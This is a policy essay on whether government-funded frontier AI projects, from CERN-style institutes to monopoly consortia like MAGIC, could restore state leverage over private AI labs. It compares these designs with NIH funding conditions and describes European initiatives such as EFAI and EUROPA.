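# Public frontier AI projects as a way to restore government leverage

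## Funding conditions and why they miss frontier AI

Private companies do nearly all the work of building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In a public frontier project, one or more governments would fund and direct this work, wholly or in large part. Some advocates want such a project for national advantage, and others want it to give governments more control. Governments have long attached safety rules to the research they fund, but they fund very little frontier AI research.

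A frontier lab is an organisation, private or public, that trains frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the leading American ones. Training uses compute, the computing power needed to make and run AI models. Engineers often measure it in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Training produces model weights, the numbers a model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Some labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Government leverage is a government's ability to change how a lab behaves by giving or withholding something the lab needs.

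### The cryptography request of 2026

In the second half of 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which handles eavesdropping and code-breaking, asked for a pause in frontier AI research on cryptography. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies had told the government. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all agreed to a pause, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters story that Geo News ran as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November.

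The two companies did not mention the pause in research in their joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They announced that they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

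The labs probably did pause, since the Reuters sources gave dates for two of the three. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also publicly accepted that the government should decide how such work proceeds, though he called encryption something of a special case. It is much less clear what would have happened if a lab had refused. The NSA is now considering further rules: security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography, a first look for the agency at significant code-breaking results, and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them. Its story does not mention any public money that the NSA could have withheld.

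In 2025 President Trump ordered the agencies that fund American life science to pause or review projects that might make pathogens more dangerous, and 40 projects stopped. The government did not have to persuade the researchers because it was funding their work.

### How a funding condition works

A funding condition is a rule that a recipient must follow to receive or keep public money. Nearly fifty years ago, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued one of the longest-running examples, its guidelines for recombinant DNA research. In this research, scientists join pieces of DNA into molecules that can copy themselves inside a living cell. The current guidelines (NIH, 2024) also cover DNA and RNA that scientists synthesise chemically.

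A university that accepts an NIH grant to study an engineered virus in mice must follow NIH's biosafety rules as a term of the award. It must set up an institutional biosafety committee, a standing panel that reviews experiments of this kind. The committee starts from the organism's risk group, which ranges from 1 (not associated with disease in healthy adults) to 4 (likely to cause serious or lethal disease for which there is usually no treatment). It then considers what the researchers plan to do with the organism and assigns one of four levels of physical containment. Certain experiments also need NIH's approval before they begin.

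The university does most of the compliance checking. It registers the committee with NIH and, under the grant terms in NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, publishes the minutes of every committee meeting held since June 2025. It must report significant problems, violations, accidents and illnesses within thirty days, and some exposures immediately. Anyone may also report a suspected breach to NIH and the university, which must then send NIH a full report.

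If the breach is real, NIH may suspend, limit or end its funding for the offending project and for other recombinant DNA research at the university. Or it may require the university to get NIH's approval before any recombinant DNA project goes ahead, which could slow down every laboratory on campus that works with engineered DNA.

The condition also covers work that NIH does not fund. NIH requires institutions to ensure that all their recombinant research complies, "irrespective of the source of funding". If a drug company pays for a second project at the same university, the same committee must review it. If that team breaks the rules, NIH can withdraw its own money from the university's other recombinant work. A small privately funded experiment can therefore put a large amount of public money at risk, which gives the university a strong reason to police it.

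When a drug company runs the experiment in its own building, its duties under the NIH guidelines depend on whether it accepts NIH funding. NIH counts any public or private entity as an institution, so a company that accepts an NIH grant for recombinant work takes on the same duties as a university. A company without NIH grants may follow the guidelines voluntarily, and may take many of the same precautions to limit liability or protect its reputation, but if it stops, NIH has no grant to withdraw and cannot penalize it. The company is still subject to other laws, such as the federal regulations on who may possess listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, which apply regardless of who funds the work. Those regulations depend on a statute, though, whereas a funding agency can write a condition into its next round of awards.

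### What has changed in US biology since May 2025

The executive order of May 2025 began a broad revision of these rules. The White House followed it in July 2026 with a policy on high-risk pathogen research, described in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) by the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). The policy appears to apply to all pathogens, whereas earlier rules used narrower lists. It refuses federal money for seven kinds of experiment, including work that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system. An independent board takes over reviews that the funding agencies used to do. Violators face the loss of federal funds and a five-year bar on new federal money for life science. The administration plans separate legislation to cover privately funded research, but Congress would have to pass it.

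NIH is meanwhile replacing its guidelines. The draft in NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) extends them from engineered DNA to biohazards in general, including natural pathogens that cause human disease. The current guidelines apply to an institution if NIH supports its recombinant research. Under the draft, any NIH funding would bring in all of an institution's biohazard work, including what is privately funded. According to NIH's side-by-side comparison (2026), institutions would also need a written assurance of compliance, which NIH must approve and which lasts four years. The draft would loosen some duties as well. For example, institutions would no longer have to report lower-risk accidents to NIH.

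These revisions tighten the government's hold on institutions that take its money but do almost nothing about those that don't. In the same notice, NIH asks the public how to encourage "voluntary compliance" at institutions it does not fund. A new federal policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA, meant to catch people who try to buy dangerous sequences, has the same gap because it covers only federally funded science. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that Congress should extend the policy to science without federal funding.

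The new pathogen policy also shows that funding conditions give a government the power to stop research, but a badly written rule can stop the wrong research. About half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight of dangerous pathogen research, told 虎嗅网's source that the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice.

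### Why the lever does not reach frontier labs

A funding condition works only if the funder pays a large share of the recipient's costs, the recipient cannot easily replace that money, and the funder finds out when someone breaks the rule. University biomedicine in the United States meets all three requirements reasonably well. NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, a university that lost its support would struggle to find another source of that size, and the biosafety committees keep written records.

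The costs of frontier AI are very different. Fortune reported from a securities filing in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) that Anthropic took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A $1 billion government research grant would be enormous by the standards of academic science, but it would equal less than six days of Anthropic's revenue in that quarter and about 0.1 per cent of its commitments.

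Some public plans are larger. In November 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). Even this continent-wide budget is a small fraction of what one company has committed to spend. It is also for building computing centres, so it overstates what Europe has available for research grants. A funder with that budget could become a useful customer or partner of a frontier lab, but could hardly pay for most of the lab's work.

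Public money is also easy to replace, at least for now. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 in the largest initial public offering on record. The base offering came to about $81 billion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A company that can raise that much from investors loses little by turning down a grant whose conditions it dislikes.

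This does not make the labs financially independent. Anthropic ran an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, and its commitments equal roughly thirteen years of revenue at that quarter's rate, so it must either grow very fast or keep raising money. Other parts of the industry depend on lenders. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The labs do depend on outside money, but it comes from customers, shareholders and creditors. If those sources stopped providing enough, a government that funded the labs could set terms, perhaps including an equity stake. That would give it real leverage, but a government could not count on such an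 opportunity arising when it wanted one.

Detection is the least clear of the three. The US government learned of the cryptographic weaknesses because the companies chose to report them, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. There are good security reasons for that, but it means outsiders cannot check the account. The government may see much more than the public does. VandeHei (2026) reported in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than people know, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

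If that report is right, the state already has some influence over frontier labs, and it does not come from grants. The limits of that influence are hard to judge from outside, because accounts differ even on basic compliance. VandeHei found it unclear whether all the labs had stopped the work, while Reuters's sources said that all three companies had paused. Nobody can look up the answer, as they could in a biosafety committee's minutes. VandeHei also reported that the NSA is the only federal agency with the staff and skill to red-team the leading models (deliberately attack them to find weaknesses), so whatever detection the government can manage depends on one intelligence agency.

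A legislature could regulate the labs directly, as Congress could regulate privately funded biology. But a government cannot copy the NIH arrangement and expect it to hold. Even if it attached excellent safety rules to a generous grant and applied them to all of a recipient's work, however that work is funded, no frontier lab would need to accept the grant.

A public frontier project is appealing because a government that trained its own models would fund the work, hold the weights and employ the researchers. Within the project, it would have more leverage than NIH has over a university. But it would need funding closer to Anthropic's financial commitments than to a research budget, and its rules would not automatically bind anyone outside. Cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian raised a similar problem with the NSA's proposals, telling Reuters, in a story carried by Geo News, that foreign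 AI companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. Private domestic labs might likewise do research that a public project's rules prohibit. It is therefore unclear whether building its own models would restore a government's leverage over frontier AI or only give it control of one more lab.

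## The proposed designs

A public frontier project's effect on government leverage depends on its design, which could leave private labs as they are or force them to stop developing frontier AI. The names of these designs are a poor guide to what they involve. "CERN for AI", the most popular name, can mean a research institute that publishes its findings or a single guarded facility with a legal monopoly on frontier AI.

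The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, catalogued 14 proposals and 3 existing projects that have used the label "CERN for AI". In the discussion of the online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, its author summarized the catalogue in a reply drafted with the AI model Claude. According to that reply, people use the label to mean a publicly funded counterweight to commercial labs, an international institute that tests models for safety, a way to keep Europe competitive in compute, or a joint effort by countries to build frontier models.

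The proposed designs differ in who pays, who owns the results, who may join, what the project builds, and whether anyone else may keep building. These differences distinguish the designs better than their names do.

### CERN and the Manhattan Project

European governments founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954 to pool money and expertise for fundamental research on a scale beyond any single country's means, according to Chatham House. CERN rests on an international treaty, takes only public money, and has a governing council with one scientific and one political delegate from each member country, according to the European research network Cairne in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them available. Seifert's *All sounds good except when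 you look* recounts that Edoardo Amaldi, the Italian physicist who campaigned for a shared accelerator after the war, was convinced that real science had to happen without the military. CERN has never had the power to stop others from building accelerators, and it leads its field largely because its machines cost too much to duplicate.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, was a secret wartime programme under the US Army. According to Belfield (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2024), the government put a significant part of the money from war bonds into a trust account that it kept secret from Congress, the Cabinet and the vice president. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had a top priority rating for scarce materials. Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists, but the United States kept both countries out of the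 decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Companies such as DuPont built and ran many of the plants under contract, while the government owned the plants and everything they produced.

Neither the Manhattan Project nor CERN had private competitors. A public frontier AI project would enter a field that private labs already lead, so its designers have to decide what happens to those labs, with little guidance from either precedent.

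### Public laboratories beside the private ones

The earliest proposals were modelled on CERN's openness. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, first called for a CERN for AI in 2017, an international research effort that would make AI a public good instead of the property of a few. He still favours the idea but now emphasises safety. In *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*, he counts himself among the supporters of a "CERN for AI safety".

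CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories now called Cairne, has campaigned for its own version of a "CERN for AI" since 2018. CLAIRE's *CERN for AI* calls for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure, along with research and "pre-competitive" development, meaning work done before companies turn it into rival products. In March 2024 the European Commission's scientific advisers proposed a narrower "CERN for AI in Science", according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Towards a European large scale initiative on Artificial Intelligence*. Both plans would give researchers better tools without restricting what companies do.

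*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several jobs that the label tends to conflate. It describes four possible institutions. A commission would establish what scientists agree on, and an organisation would set safety standards and perhaps check compliance; neither would build anything. An AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them compute and access to advanced models. A Frontier AI Collaborative would develop or acquire frontier AI and spread access to it, especially in countries that could not otherwise afford it. The paper compares only the Safety Project to CERN. It likens the Collaborative to bodies such as Gavi, a partnership of governments and private organisations that supplies vaccines to poorer countries.

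The Safety Project's researchers would need to study the most advanced models, which private companies hold, and Ho and colleagues warn that the project could struggle to get access. They also doubt whether drawing safety researchers away from the labs would be worthwhile. The public institute would have very little leverage over any lab that could end its research by closing an account.

A public institute with its own frontier models would avoid that problem. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes a European institute with a budget of €30–35 billion over three years, most of it for compute. The institute would fund between three and ten research programmes on approaches that companies neglect, such as systems with mathematical proof that they stay within set limits. The report advises Europe against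 trying to beat the American companies at their own method, because they have more experience and better infrastructure. The institute would still train large models, partly for the income and partly to teach its staff to run big projects.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), the centre's second report, describes how the institution would be set up. The founding members would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. These countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives, while two boards of independent experts would oversee the mission and decisions to scale up and deploy models. The institute would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of research partnership that the EU treaties already provide for. The EU, the member countries and private partners would fund it,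 and it would also earn money by licensing its technology and renting out compute.

Juijn and colleagues depart from the CERN model by proposing to take money from companies that pass a screening. Cairne counts purely public funding among the causes of CERN's success, because it protects decisions from private interests. If the companies' share became large, they could threaten to withdraw it, which would put the institute under the same kind of pressure that a funding agency puts on a university.

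A government could also build a public laboratory alone. Supporters often call this a "public option", meaning a service that the state offers alongside private ones, as public libraries exist alongside bookshops. In *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue that the US government should fund, own and operate its own AI so that it depends less on a handful of companies. Some European governments have already paid for smaller public models.

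A public option would give a government its own staff who know how to train frontier models, and another supplier if a private lab refused to serve it. That would be a real gain for the United States, where the NSA is reportedly the only federal agency able to red-team the leading models. It would help officials tell when a lab is misleading them and perhaps write better rules, but a public option would not by itself make a lab comply.

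### A national programme to reach AGI first

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up to monitor the security effects of trade with China, asked Congress in its 2024 annual report to set up and pay for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, with the aim of "racing to and acquiring" AGI. It suggested that Congress give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give AI goods a "DX" rating, the highest priority for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others.

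The recommendation is in effect a very large procurement programme. The government would not take ownership of any lab or run the research itself, and companies without a contract could carry on. The DX rating resembles the priority that Groves had for scarce materials, but little else in the recommendation resembles the Manhattan Project.

Such contracts could restore something like a funding condition, because a lab that relied on them would have public money to lose. The commission did not propose using them that way, and its goal of getting AGI before China would make that difficult, because a government with that goal would struggle to credibly threaten to stop paying the companies building it.

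Chessen and Martell proposed in 2025 to model a national effort on the Apollo programme instead. NASA, a civilian agency, ran the moon landings in public, Congress funded them openly, and private contractors built most of the hardware. Outsiders could scrutinise an Apollo-style programme much more easily than a secret one. The government would still have to decide what to do about labs that preferred to work alone.

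### Gathering the labs into one project

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes merging competing efforts into a civilian project in which a small but growing coalition of companies and countries would pool their resources. They would first design highly secure chips and data centres. Next they would work together on safety research, with companies testing one another's models for flaws, and agree on a plan for making AI more capable. They would combine compute, engineers and trade secrets only after that, to build systems well beyond human level. Finally they would distribute the benefits, often as weaker versions of the best models. Brundage expects these steps to overlap somewhat, but he puts security and safety first because thieves could otherwise take whatever the project produced.

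A merged project would concentrate a great deal of power, and Brundage regards this as one of the main ways it could make things worse. He proposes keeping the AI in one place while spreading control over it. Governments and the public would have a say in the rules for AI behaviour, major decisions would need approval from a wider group, and people chosen at random might make some of those decisions. He leaves open how the participants would sell what they invent, and is unsure whether to allow military work.

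Companies would join voluntarily. One reason Brundage gives is that a joint project might save them from being regulated out of existence or nationalised. If they join for that reason, the government needs a credible threat of regulation or nationalisation before the project starts. Otherwise the leading lab, which has the most to lose by sharing its secrets, has the weakest reason to join.

Belfield proposes a more forceful way to bring the labs in, through a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. He thinks the common name for this kind of project, a "CERN for AI", is misleading because frontier AI has significant military uses and particle physics does not. His preferred model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads, allies share the cost and gain access according to what they contribute, and a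 private company is the main contractor. The US government would probably make the decisions, but allies and companies could object or leave.

The partnership would begin with a pilot of one cluster of the newest chips and one frontier model, with stringent safety tests throughout. If that went well, the members would pay for a larger cluster, and then another, as CERN's members did with successive accelerators. Private labs would come in later, when chip makers would sell their most advanced chips preferentially, and eventually perhaps exclusively, to the partnership for a set period. Belfield stresses that this is not a ban. A lab that stayed outside could not easily train a frontier model of its own, but it could buy the older chips later and train smaller models, or build products on the partnership's models.

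Belfield argues for this design by ranking three possible builders of advanced AI on seven criteria. In the table, 1 is best.

| Criterion | What it means | Private companies | One national government | US-led allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | Physical, staff and computer security prevent theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
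| Safe | The builder deploys AI only after rigorous tests show that it is safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | It avoids harmful races that lead to shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It carries little risk of instability or violent conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | The builder is unlikely to use AI against people's rights or against democracy | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | It has a reasonable chance of happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

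The allied partnership ranks first on five criteria and last on feasibility. These rankings are Belfield's own judgements, which he offers as a contribution to the debate. They don't show how far apart the designs are, so a design ranks last on feasibility whether it is slightly harder to set up than its rivals or nearly impossible. Some criteria also overlap. Including allies reassures rival states, which improves the partnership's rank both for avoiding races and for keeping the peace. The table still shows that "public or private?" is too simple a question, because Belfield ranks a purely national project above the companies on legitimacy, security and safety, but below them on all three criteria that concern conflict and misuse.

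### A monopoly for one project

Two further designs would forbid frontier training elsewhere. The less radical one copies Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, studied its history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) and thought it a useful precedent because satellites, like AGI, were commercially valuable and strategically important, whereas CERN was a scientific project and the Manhattan Project a military one.

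The United States and its allies set up Intelsat in 1964. Members invested capital and received satellite service, a financial return and free access to the technical information. COMSAT, a private company that the US government had established for the purpose, managed the system and hired other firms to build the satellites. Each member's share of the votes depended on its use of the system, which the members first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes.

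A majority of that size would normally have left the other members with no influence, so the agreement required the United States to secure another 12.5 per cent of the vote for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 per cent, so the United States needed at least some European votes. If the members still disagreed after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent for certain decisions, including those on budgets and launches. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them.

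Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade, but the United States lost its dominant position when permanent agreements took effect in 1973. MacAskill and Hadshar claimed only that a joint project to build AGI could work and could benefit both the United States and its allies, not that countries should pursue one.

MacAskill went further in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he presents as work in progress. The founders of his "Intelsat for AGI" would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the chip supply chain: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more existing labs and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than those labs would otherwise attempt. The United States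 would own 52 per cent and the other founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that agree to stop training frontier models would also receive shares, as would later investors, including companies, but only countries could vote.

With 52 per cent of the votes, the US government could settle most questions alone. The exceptions would include the release of model weights, deployment, and the basic values that developers train into the models. These would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any such decision, because the other members would never hold more than 48 per cent of the votes, but it would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders to pass one. The aim, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give allies real influence over a few decisions, which should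 make the plan easier for Washington to accept.

Members would ban frontier training outside the project. Countries that did not join would face the international equivalent of a funding condition. If they agreed to stop such training, they would receive cheap access to the models, a share of the equity and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. If they refused, they would be shut out of trade in AI.

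Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the strictest design in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Signatory countries would ban all other training above a set amount of compute and require cloud companies to prevent it. Later they would also track advanced chips and restrict exports to countries that had not joined. The Future of Life Institute (2024) uses "CERN for AI" in a similar sense, to mean a single facility that would centralise frontier training runs.

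The suggested limit on training was 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-4, released the same year as the MAGIC proposal, took about twenty times as many. The moratorium would therefore have stopped companies from training models as large as those they had already built, as well as larger ones. Hausenloy and colleagues expected to lower the limit over time, because better methods let developers get the same performance from less compute.

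MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe, rather than trying to build powerful AI quickly. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. Its first products would probably be narrow scientific tools, such as tools for medicine, and all members would share the benefits. Any country could join, but only a carefully selected group would take part in the most sensitive research. To show that such research could be kept secret, Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the US military concealed the nature of the Manhattan Project even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. They do not address whether governments would agree to the moratorium.

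### The designs compared

| Design | Who pays | Who owns or benefits from the results | Who may join | What it builds | May others keep building frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIRE's institute | Governments | The public, which owns the infrastructure | European researchers | Shared compute and early-stage research | Yes |
| AI Safety Project (Ho and colleagues) | Left open | Left open | Leading researchers and engineers | Safety research | Yes |
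| European institute (Petropoulos and colleagues) | EU, member countries, private partners | The institute licenses its technology; members share benefits | EU and EEA countries, trusted partners | Trustworthy general-purpose AI | Yes |
| National public option | One government | That government | One country | Public models and compute | Yes |
| US commission's AGI programme | US Congress | Left open | US companies, as contractors | AGI | Yes |
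| Merged civilian project (Brundage) | Countries and companies | Commercial rights left open; wide access | A growing coalition of both | AI well beyond human level | The project aims to outpace them |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | US, allies, companies, investors | Companies profit; licensed bodies in member countries get the models | US allies and Western companies | Frontier models, up to AGI | In practice no, once it buys all the newest chips |
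| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Shareholders, chiefly the US | Shareholders, with some equity for co-operating countries | Nine founders, then other countries and large companies | AGI, then superintelligence | No |
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Signatory countries | All signatories | Any country | Provably safe AI, narrow tools first | No, above a compute limit |

### What each design would do for leverage

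In 2026 the NSA asked a lab to pause its cryptography research. Suppose a lab refused such a request. An open European institute could stop its own cryptographers but not the lab's. A US government with a public option would be in much the same position, although its own experts could judge how dangerous the lab's work was. Under the commission's AGI programme, the government could threaten to cancel the lab's contract, but cancelling it would delay the government's own goal.

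In Belfield's partnership, the government could deny the lab the next generation of chips. The lab could still use the models it already had, so the threat would work slowly, but it would matter a great deal to any company that hoped to stay at the frontier. Under Intelsat for AGI, the lab would be a contractor with no legal way to train a frontier model for itself. Under MAGIC, no private lab would do frontier work. Each signatory government would also lose some freedom, because it would share control of the only project with all the others.

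An open institute could even leave governments with less leverage than they have now. If it publishes a cheaper way to train capable models, private labs can adopt the method immediately without owing anything in return. Juijn and colleagues count companies' use of the institute's research as a benefit, and it may well be one for the European economy. Hausenloy and colleagues worry that MAGIC might, for safety reasons, develop a technique for getting more out of small models, and that this technique would make the largest models much more capable if it spread. They would therefore vet research before sharing it, even with member countries. Both kinds of project have been called a CERN for AI, although CLAIRE's institute would give outside labs new tools and MAGIC would close those labs down.

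In the exclusive designs, most of the leverage comes from the rules around the laboratory. A group of governments that could enforce MAGIC's moratorium would control private frontier AI even without building a laboratory. The laboratory offers countries and researchers something in exchange for giving up their own projects, which may make the moratorium easier to accept. Similarly, in Belfield's plan, the chip allocation constrains the labs, and the partnership gives them a reason to accept that constraint.

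This supports the main complaint in *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, which argues that the politically realistic version, a new public lab that tries to catch up, would do little for safety. It argues that a pause combined with a merger of the leading companies would help but is very unlikely to happen. Even Mistral, a French company well behind the leaders, would resist a merger. It favors an international treaty limiting AI, followed by an inspection agency like the one for nuclear energy.

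The argument assumes that AI safety mainly lacks enforcement and political will, not research. Some supporters of public laboratories disagree. Juijn and colleagues consider trustworthy AI an unsolved scientific problem that companies neglect because they copy one another's methods. If they are right, a public institute could be worth its cost even without power over private labs, because it might discover how to make AI safe, perhaps cheaply, and share the method freely. But private labs could still ignore the method if it made their models slower or more expensive, so some other authority would have to make it compulsory.

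## Public AI model projects and what they have built

Several governments, especially in Europe, have begun to fund large AI models. All of these projects operate alongside the private labs. The best funded is a few days old and others have yet to release a model, so their budgets and rules are easier to judge than their results.

### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, seven EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) at a technology summit in Paris. The countries want to create a non-profit laboratory that practises open science, which usually means sharing methods and results. They argue in the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) that some AI research takes too long for venture capitalists and needs too much computing power and engineering for universities.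 EFAI would do that research, keep leading researchers in Europe and help start new companies. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

EFAI launched later than its backers had hoped. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), which published the reports by Juijn and Petropoulos, described a "European Frontier AI Initiative" that France, Germany and the Commission would launch in the first quarter of 2026. This was almost certainly EFAI under an earlier name. In February its organisers had still not settled the funding, location or leadership, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*. EFAI now has more countries behind it, some money, and an advisory committee that includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish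 research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

The founders want to look beyond large language models, the text-predicting systems from which today's leading AI grew. According to Bertuzzi, the early priorities were reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), agents that carry out tasks on their own, AI for robots and other machines, and world models, which predict how an environment will change. Others already work on these subjects, and frontier labs rely on reinforcement learning and sell agents. To overtake labs with far more compute, EFAI will need better ideas in these areas, or ideas that companies have no commercial reason to pursue.

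EFAI will start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have made an initial commitment of €800 million over five years. They include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl. The €800 million may or may not be part of the €1 billion. If it is, companies are supplying up to 80 per cent of the starting money; if not, they are supplying at most 44 per cent.

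The participating countries also plan to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 AI chips running continuously. At an assumed price of €2 per GPU-hour, this would be worth €1 billion in total, more than the companies have promised. The governments could therefore withhold substantial support if the laboratory ignored their conditions. But EFAI's partners include a chip designer and a cloud provider, which are unusually well placed to replace public compute, so the governments' leverage would depend partly on whether they did so.

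The formal rules favour the governments. The founders plan to set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, a legal body for projects that several EU countries run together. Under EU law, countries must hold most of the votes in such a consortium, however much its private members pay. If the consortium governs the laboratory, the companies could not outvote the governments. But the companies could decline to renew their support after five years, and a director who needed an average of €160 million a year from them would have to take that into account.

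The founders announced two conditions, non-profit status and open science, which affect who may profit from the work and who may see it. Neither is a safety rule, but the consortium's statutes or the terms on which it uses public computers may still include safety requirements. *Frontier AI Initiative* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, describes an EU initiative to coordinate governance as well as research and infrastructure, and CFG asked for "appropriate security measures" and more reliable models.

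Open science could interfere with safety. Suppose EFAI's researchers found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did. A laboratory with a strict duty to publish would have to violate that duty to restrict access to the findings. If it had already released the weights of the model used to find the weaknesses, nobody could take the copies back. EFAI's founders could avoid this problem by writing an exception for hazardous results and deciding who may invoke it.

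### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge and EUROPA

The Commission is also supporting a more conventional model. In February 2026 it launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a contest to choose one European project to train a model with at least 400 billion parameters (the model's numerical weights). The model should outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the main prize was up to 2.5 per cent of the computing capacity of EuroHPC, Europe's joint supercomputing programme, for one year.

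*AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026), from the Italian supercomputing centre Cineca, lists several conditions for applicants. A private company had to lead the project, and the industrial members had to be under EU control. Applicants needed experience with models of more than 100 billion parameters and with all the official EU languages. The winner would have to make the model's weights and architecture open and comply fully with the EU AI Act. The European Digital SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* also mentions a commitment to "European values".

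In June the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Milan company Domyn, to build an open model in the EU's 24 official languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Domyn, formerly iGenius, already had models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* reported. Trabucchi's *Frontier AI Grand Challenge* argued that the choice was also geopolitical. But European control is limited, because Domyn develops its technology with Nvidia and, as Domyn (2026) announced, is building a supercomputer with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates.

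A model with 400 billion parameters would not have been unusually large even when the contest began. Meta had released one with 405 billion in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released one with 671 billion that December. Parameter count is also a loose guide to ability, because the contest encouraged "mixture-of-experts" designs, which divide a model into parts and use only a few of them for each word.

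Compute is a better guide, and the compute prize was small. EuroHPC had procured 12 supercomputers by the time of the contest, according to EuroHPC JU (2026). The most powerful, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 AI chips. A 2.5 per cent share of JUPITER would be about 600 chips for a year, and the same share of all EuroHPC's machines would be perhaps two or three times as many. EFAI's planned allocation is several times larger than this award, which Domyn calls one of the largest the EU has ever made.

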